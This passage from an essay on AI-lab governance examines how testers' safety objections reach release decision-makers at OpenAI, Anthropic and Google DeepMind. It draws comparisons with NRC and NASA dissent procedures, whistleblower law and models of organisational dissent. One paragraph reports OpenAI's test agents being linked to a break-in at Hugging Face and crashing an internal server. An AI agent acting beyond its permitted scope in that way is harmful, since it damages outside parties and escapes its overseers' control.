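This calculation assumes that the managers judge independently. If they all think alike, an objection that convinces one will convince the rest, and 80 percent of objections will get through. Real companies are probably somewhere in between. The calculation also assumes that an objection either arrives intact or doesn't arrive at all, which is optimistic because objections can be weakened on the way. Engineers' concerns about *Columbia*'s wing reached the mission managers only as a three-minute item.

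### What a direct channel adds, and what it costs

Letting testers take objections straight to the top would keep managers from blocking sound ones, but managers also stop objections that deserve to be stopped. In an invented example, staff raise 100 objections a year, 20 sound and 80 mistaken, and each manager passes on a mistaken one with a probability of 0.4. The company then opens a direct channel, and half of the people whose objections were blocked use it.

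| Route to the chief executive | Sound objections that arrive | Mistaken objections that arrive | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four managers | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 80 percent |
| Four managers, plus a direct channel | 14 of 20 | 41 of 80 | 26 percent |
| Four managers, plus a direct channel that one expert screens | 13 of 20 | 18 of 80 | 42 percent |

The open channel brings in six more sound objections and 39 more mistaken ones. That is worthwhile if missing a sound objection does more harm than about seven wasted inquiries. It surely does when the objection concerns a biological weapon and an inquiry takes two days, but it may not if every objection delays a release by three weeks. So a company can let almost anyone use the channel, as long as an objection starts an inquiry and does not automatically stop the launch.

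A chief executive who finds that three reports in four are wrong will also start to skim them. The expert in the last row screens out more than half of the mistaken objections and only about one sound objection, but this works only if the expert doesn't answer to the people who want the launch.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders "can approve or reject these recommendations". The group consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group also reviews evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI didn't name the members when it updated the framework in April 2025, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps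 down abruptly* reported at the time. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how many members reported to someone responsible for meeting a launch date.

The Safety and Security Committee has more power. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for allowing OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which it did in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers from two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, examines each condition. Under these conditions, the company's directors may consider only its mission on safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests, and the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release.

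The committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Both formal delays came before OpenAI rated Astra "Critical". Neither the models nor the reasons are public, so it is unclear whether the committee overruled executives who wanted to release or requested a short delay that they readily accepted.

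A committee can stop only what it hears about, and the July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much can happen at lower levels of a company. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's own tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about these early signs. A direct channel to the committee might not have helped, because the people closest to the problem don't seem to have thought it serious enough to need one.

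The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so it isn't clear what counts as a "safety and security" matter. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety".

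Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, where they have to consider its business. The attorneys general let Kolter sit only on the nonprofit's board, and gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to find a second such director. It had not done so in September, but the OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's AI standards centre. He joins the committee and will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This appears to meet the condition, and it gives the committee a second member who understands the technical evidence and has no duty to the company's shareholders.

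The advisory group's position is weaker in law than in OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code, mentions the group's recommendations as one input when OpenAI justifies accepting a risk. The group's wider job of judging whether a model has crossed a threshold appears only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI's leaders bypassed the group on that question, they would violate a voluntary commitment but might not break the law.

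### Anthropic's two deciders

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. Either can presumably refuse to sign, so a release would need the safety officer's agreement. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. If Kaplan still holds the job, both deciders are cofounders, and the safety officer is hardly independent of research.

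The policy has a good provision for dissent. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in its methods and gaps in its analysis. This feedback goes with the report to the two deciders, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, which makes it harder for a manager to leave out an objection unnoticed.

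However, the board and trust normally receive all this after the decision. Anthropic also publishes these reports only every three to six months. It promises an extra analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, but doesn't say whether objections to that analysis must also reach the board.

The rule that two people decide has one important exception. If a major reason for going ahead is that competitors' models already pose similar risks, Anthropic's board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Google lets its decision-makers use much the same argument but doesn't name anyone outside the normal process who has to agree. Anthropic's rule is better, since almost any company in a race can make this argument.

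The officer's standard became looser, though, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces back to the first version of the policy. The deciders now weigh risks against benefits, and Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. An objector who could once point to the commitment now has to persuade the deciders that the release warrants a pause.

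#### A channel for broken rules

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like. The recipients they can choose from include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. A director can receive complaints about the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach with a material safety risk. The company promises to protect people who report, and a separate policy it made public in March 2026 added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

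This channel is well designed on paper, but it is for reporting broken rules. Suppose a tester believes a model is too dangerous to release, and the two deciders read the tester's evidence, follow every step of the procedure and release the model anyway. Nobody has breached the policy, so the tester has nothing to report through it. The tester's disagreement should be in the internal feedback, which a trustee may read some weeks later.

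#### What can the trust do after the flotation?

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The trust's power comes from a special class of stock with no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, while a single share belonging to the seven cofounders carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. After the flotation, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders can decide the other three by themselves.

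The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the registration statement, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Both could be true if the trust has a veto over a short list of matters. One publicly known example is its approval of Risk Reports that rely on competitors' behaviour. The trustees can also demand an outside review of a report, and they approve the choice of reviewer.

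For any other release, the trust would have to act through the board. It could raise concerns with its four directors and replace them if they did nothing. The new directors could then overrule the chief executive. This might take weeks, and a release can't be undone once someone has used the model to cause harm. The threat of removal may still make directors listen earlier.

Several things could weaken the threat. In early October, loops, a pseudonymous author on the LessWrong forum, wrote in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the trust's four board seats was empty and that the chief executive could break a tie. With three directors on each side, the trust would have had no majority in a dispute. This was under the pre-flotation charter, and the new one may differ. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz (2026),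 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The same commentary says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which is fair, judging by its members. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four: Stubbs, the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, and a former chair of the Federal Reserve. A fifth seat was vacant. The members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and some have a lot of experience weighing expert advice, but they would depend on someone else to tell them if a test had been too easy.

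No case in which the trust, the board or the Responsible Scaling Officer blocked a release appears to be public.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google publishes the least about who can stop a model. In April 2025 DeepMind described two internal councils. Its chief operating officer and Helen King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, led a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence. An earlier version of Google's safety framework had named both councils, and a compliance council elsewhere in Google, among the bodies that might help govern the framework. The current version names no such body, though Google says elsewhere that its Launch Review forum approves new models.

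Both councils were inside DeepMind, which has since got a new head and whose responsibility team has moved to global affairs. Google doesn't seem to have said whether King still co-chairs the council, who now sits on the forum, or where a tester should go if the forum dismisses a finding. The answers may be good, but a tester who has just joined global affairs needs to know them before a launch.

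| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | Company leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft and criticise the Risk Report | Responsibility team and safety councils, if their role is unchanged |
| Who can overrule the deciders | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The board; the trust too, if the case rests on competitors | Not public |
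| Is there a public record of a stop? | Two formal delays, with no details | None known | None known for a Gemini model |

OpenAI does better in this comparison than its reporting lines suggest. Its safety staff work for a research executive, but a committee above the executives has a duty to ignore profits and has delayed models. That doesn't show whether the staff can reach the committee. A company would need both a way for objections to reach the top, which Anthropic has described, and a body there that can act on them, which OpenAI has described. The board committees in the White House accord could be that body, but only if the internal safety teams tell them about disagreements.

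### How a nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has long had formal procedures for staff who think the agency is making a technical mistake. An employee whose approval a document needs can withhold it and attach the reasons, which is called non-concurrence. An employee can also file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency already holds. Managers then appoint a small panel of people who had no part in the decision, and the employee can propose candidates for one seat. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must decide and explain the decision in writing. The employee can appeal to the agency's most senior career official, and the file can become public if the employee agrees.

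Michael Peck, a former lead inspector for the agency at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. Peck argued that newly studied faults near the plant could shake it harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should close until its owner showed the plant could withstand the shaking. The agency disagreed and rejected Peck's appeal in 2014, but senior people had to read the argument and answer it in writing, and outsiders could later judge both sides.

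In most years, the agency's staff of several thousand has filed only a handful of differing opinions. This could mean that employees settle most disputes informally, or that they are afraid to file. In 2016, seven agency engineers worried about an electrical fault at reactors petitioned the agency as private citizens. These engineers, at least, didn't trust the internal procedures to get a result quickly enough.

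Fear is part of the explanation. Renée Pedersen, who ran the agency's programme for differing views, studied reprisal there in 2018. Some staff who had raised formal disagreements believed that doing so had damaged their careers, and others said they would keep quiet because of what they had seen happen to colleagues. These are employees' own accounts, and a manager might explain a poor appraisal differently. But believing that dissent damages careers discourages people from speaking up about as much as actual reprisal does.

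The panel takes months, which would usually be too slow for an AI developer. Refusing to approve a document is much quicker, because the refusal comes before the decision and stays attached to the document. Anthropic's internal feedback is somewhat similar, but the NRC's version also puts a name on the objection and requires a reply.

### NASA's formal dissent

NASA adopted a procedure for dissent after the loss of *Columbia*. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite the disagreement, or dissent formally. NASA reserves formal dissent for matters important enough to need a higher manager's attention.

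At NASA, the dissenter and the manager together write down the facts they agree on. They then set out their disagreement, with each side's reasons and recommendation, and take the document to the next level of management. If the dissenter is still not satisfied, the dispute can go higher, as far as the administrator. In an emergency, they can argue in person and write it up later.

The shared statement of facts is a clever way to address the problem of objections being weakened before they reach the top. For the model that scored 63 percent two weeks before launch, the research lead and the tester would both have to sign a page with the score, the margin of error and the company's limit of 60. The lead could still argue that the new prompting method was unrealistic, but the chief executive would see those figures instead of reading only that "evaluation work" was "ongoing".

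It is hard to measure how well this works. The two officials who opposed the *Discovery* launch in 2006 chose not to appeal, so even senior people with a right to appeal may not use it. In August 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return from the space station in Boeing's Starliner, a new capsule with faulty thrusters. Boeing considered it safe enough, but NASA's engineers couldn't agree on how the thrusters would behave, and NASA brought the capsule back empty. It landed safely. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, referred to the shuttle accidents when he announced the decision. The memory of losing two crews may therefore have mattered more than any procedure, and no AI developer has a comparable memory to draw on.

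### What if the company won't listen?

An employee whose objection fails inside the company can take it to the authorities, and the law now protects some AI staff who do. California's SB 53 covers employees of the largest models' developers who are responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish or silence them for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that it poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

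The bigger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Employers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A person may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If an employer takes action against someone who made a report, it must show that it had a reason other than the report.

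These laws give much more protection to a tester who finds that managers falsified a safety report than to one who thinks managers drew the wrong conclusion from an honest report. A score of 63 with a margin of error of 8 is evidence of a possible danger, but a court might not consider that danger specific and substantial. An employee who wrongly expects protection could lose both their job and the case. The EU's directive covers breaches of law, which may not include a poor decision about risk.

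The deadlines are also long for this industry, since a company can release several models in three months. The main benefit is probably that a research executive who knows a tester could go to the attorney general has a reason to settle the matter properly inside the company. In banking, by contrast, the OCC's standards make taking significant disagreements to the board part of risk staff's normal work, so they can object without becoming whistleblowers.

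### Why a decision-maker may need people who disagree

So far an objection has needed a route to someone with power. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, who also modelled the trader and the risk manager, suggests that an objection can have an effect even without such a route. In the paper's model, a decision-maker chooses a project and an implementer has to carry it out, and each has a favourite. The decision-maker can't force the implementer to work hard, so they have to consider which project the implementer will believe in.

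Suppose a research executive must choose between launching a model now and delaying it to add safeguards. Only one choice is right, and the test results point to it 70 percent of the time. The chosen plan succeeds only if it is the right one and the engineers put in the effort. They do so if their chance of success multiplied by their reward for it is greater than the burden of the effort, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

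The test results favour delay, but the executive would rather launch. If the engineers would also rather launch, with a reward of 1 for a successful launch and 0.5 for a successful delay, then

- a delay succeeds with a probability of 0.7 × (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.245
- a launch succeeds with a probability of 0.3 × (0.3 × 1) = 0.09

The executive ignores the evidence if a successful launch is worth more than 0.245 ÷ 0.09 = 2.7 times as much to them as a successful delay. The next table repeats this calculation for engineers with other preferences. Its last column gives the chance of success when the evidence favours a launch and the executive orders one.

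| Engineers | The executive ignores the evidence if a successful launch is worth more than | Chance that a well-supported launch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| They prefer to launch (1 for a launch, 0.5 for a delay) | 2.7 times a successful delay | 49 percent |
| They don't mind which (0.75 for either) | 5.4 times | 37 percent |
| They prefer to delay (0.5 for a launch, 1 for a delay) | 10.9 times | 25 percent |

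Sceptical engineers have no veto, but they make the executive four times as hard to tempt into a launch that goes against the evidence. The executive follows the evidence because engineers who dislike the launch won't work hard on it when the results are already unfavourable. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the same engineers also put less effort into a launch that deserves to go ahead. Landier and colleagues conclude that a company gains from dissent mainly when uncertainty is high and the evidence is informative, which describes the release of a powerful new model fairly well.

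They also describe a second benefit, which arises when only the decision-maker sees the evidence. If the engineers know that their scepticism makes the executive careful, they can take an order to launch as a sign that the results were good, and they work harder. They would learn nothing from the order if they knew that the executive would launch regardless of the evidence.

The model supports putting safety specialists inside projects, a kind of integration that companies rarely mention. Those specialists can withhold some of their work, as can engineers who share their worries. A separate reviewer has nothing to withhold unless the release needs the reviewer's signature. The model also suggests that a company harms itself by staffing a project only with people who want to launch, however good its review board is.

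Some evidence for this comes from ordinary companies. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (2013) counted how many of a company's top executives had joined before the chief executive took over, on the theory that such people owe the chief executive less. Companies with fewer of them were less profitable and did worse for shareholders after large acquisitions. Having an independent board didn't change the result. This is only a correlation, and a strong chief executive may both replace colleagues and overpay for acquisitions.

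In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as CEO. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had full formal authority to remove him, but it could not enforce the decision when employees the company needed sided with him. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release has not faced similar staff opposition, at least in public.

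### Do vetoes make people hide things?

Many people who work in safety worry that giving safety staff a veto could discourage engineers from telling them about problems. An engineer may happily discuss a strange test result with a colleague who can only give advice, but may keep it quiet if that colleague can cancel six months of work. Safety staff would then have more power to act on problems but would hear about fewer of them.

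Suppose, using invented numbers, that advisers hear about 90 percent of serious problems and persuade managers to act on 40 percent of those, which is 36 percent of the total. Staff with a veto might get action on 90 percent of the problems they hear about, so they do better than the advisers as long as they hear about more than 40 percent. Engineers would have to keep most problems from them before the veto did more harm than good. But if advisers already persuade managers 80 percent of the time, the veto does more harm than good once staff hear about less than 80 percent of problems. A veto is therefore riskier for a company with good working relationships than for one where managers routinely ignore their advisers.

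Aviation offers evidence that people tell less to those who can punish them. In the mid-1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes, but they were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA, which kept its power to ground people, generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. The system has since received more than two million reports.

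An AI developer could divide the work in the same way. Testers who sit with the engineers would look for problems and give advice, and a separate body, such as a board committee, would decide whether to hold a release. Some of the reluctance would remain, because the engineers would know that a bad result might still reach that body. It would probably be smaller if a published limit triggered the hold, because the tester would then be reporting a number rather than choosing to stop the launch.

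Testers should also be able to open every version of a model and its training records without asking. An engineer who wants to hide something would then have to falsify a record, which is much rarer than failing to mention a problem.
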